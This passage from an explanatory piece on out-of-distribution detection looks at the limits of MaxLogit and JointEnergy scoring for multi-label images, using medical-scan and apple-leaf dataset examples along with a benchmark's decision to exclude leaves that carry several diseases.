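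MaxLogit and JointEnergy suit that definition because a confident prediction of "dog" is enough for a high score. Finding unknown objects in images that also contain known ones requires a different test. In a medical scan, a familiar abnormality could mask an unfamiliar one that matters more. Scoring each region separately, as in the road scenes, could reveal the unfamiliar abnormality, but a single score for the whole image mostly reflects the familiar one.

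In the opposite case, an image correctly has no labels. For example, a classifier for abnormalities in chest scans should assign no labels when the patient is healthy. JointEnergy would then be low, as it would for a photograph of a car, so the detector would flag an ordinary scan. The apple-leaf dataset avoids this by having a class for healthy leaves.

The original version of the leaf dataset also included leaves with several diseases, but *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* left them out, partly because overlapping classes make it harder to define what counts as OOD. A leaf with both rust and an unknown disease could count as in-distribution if the user wants to confirm the rust, or as OOD if the user wants to discover the new disease.
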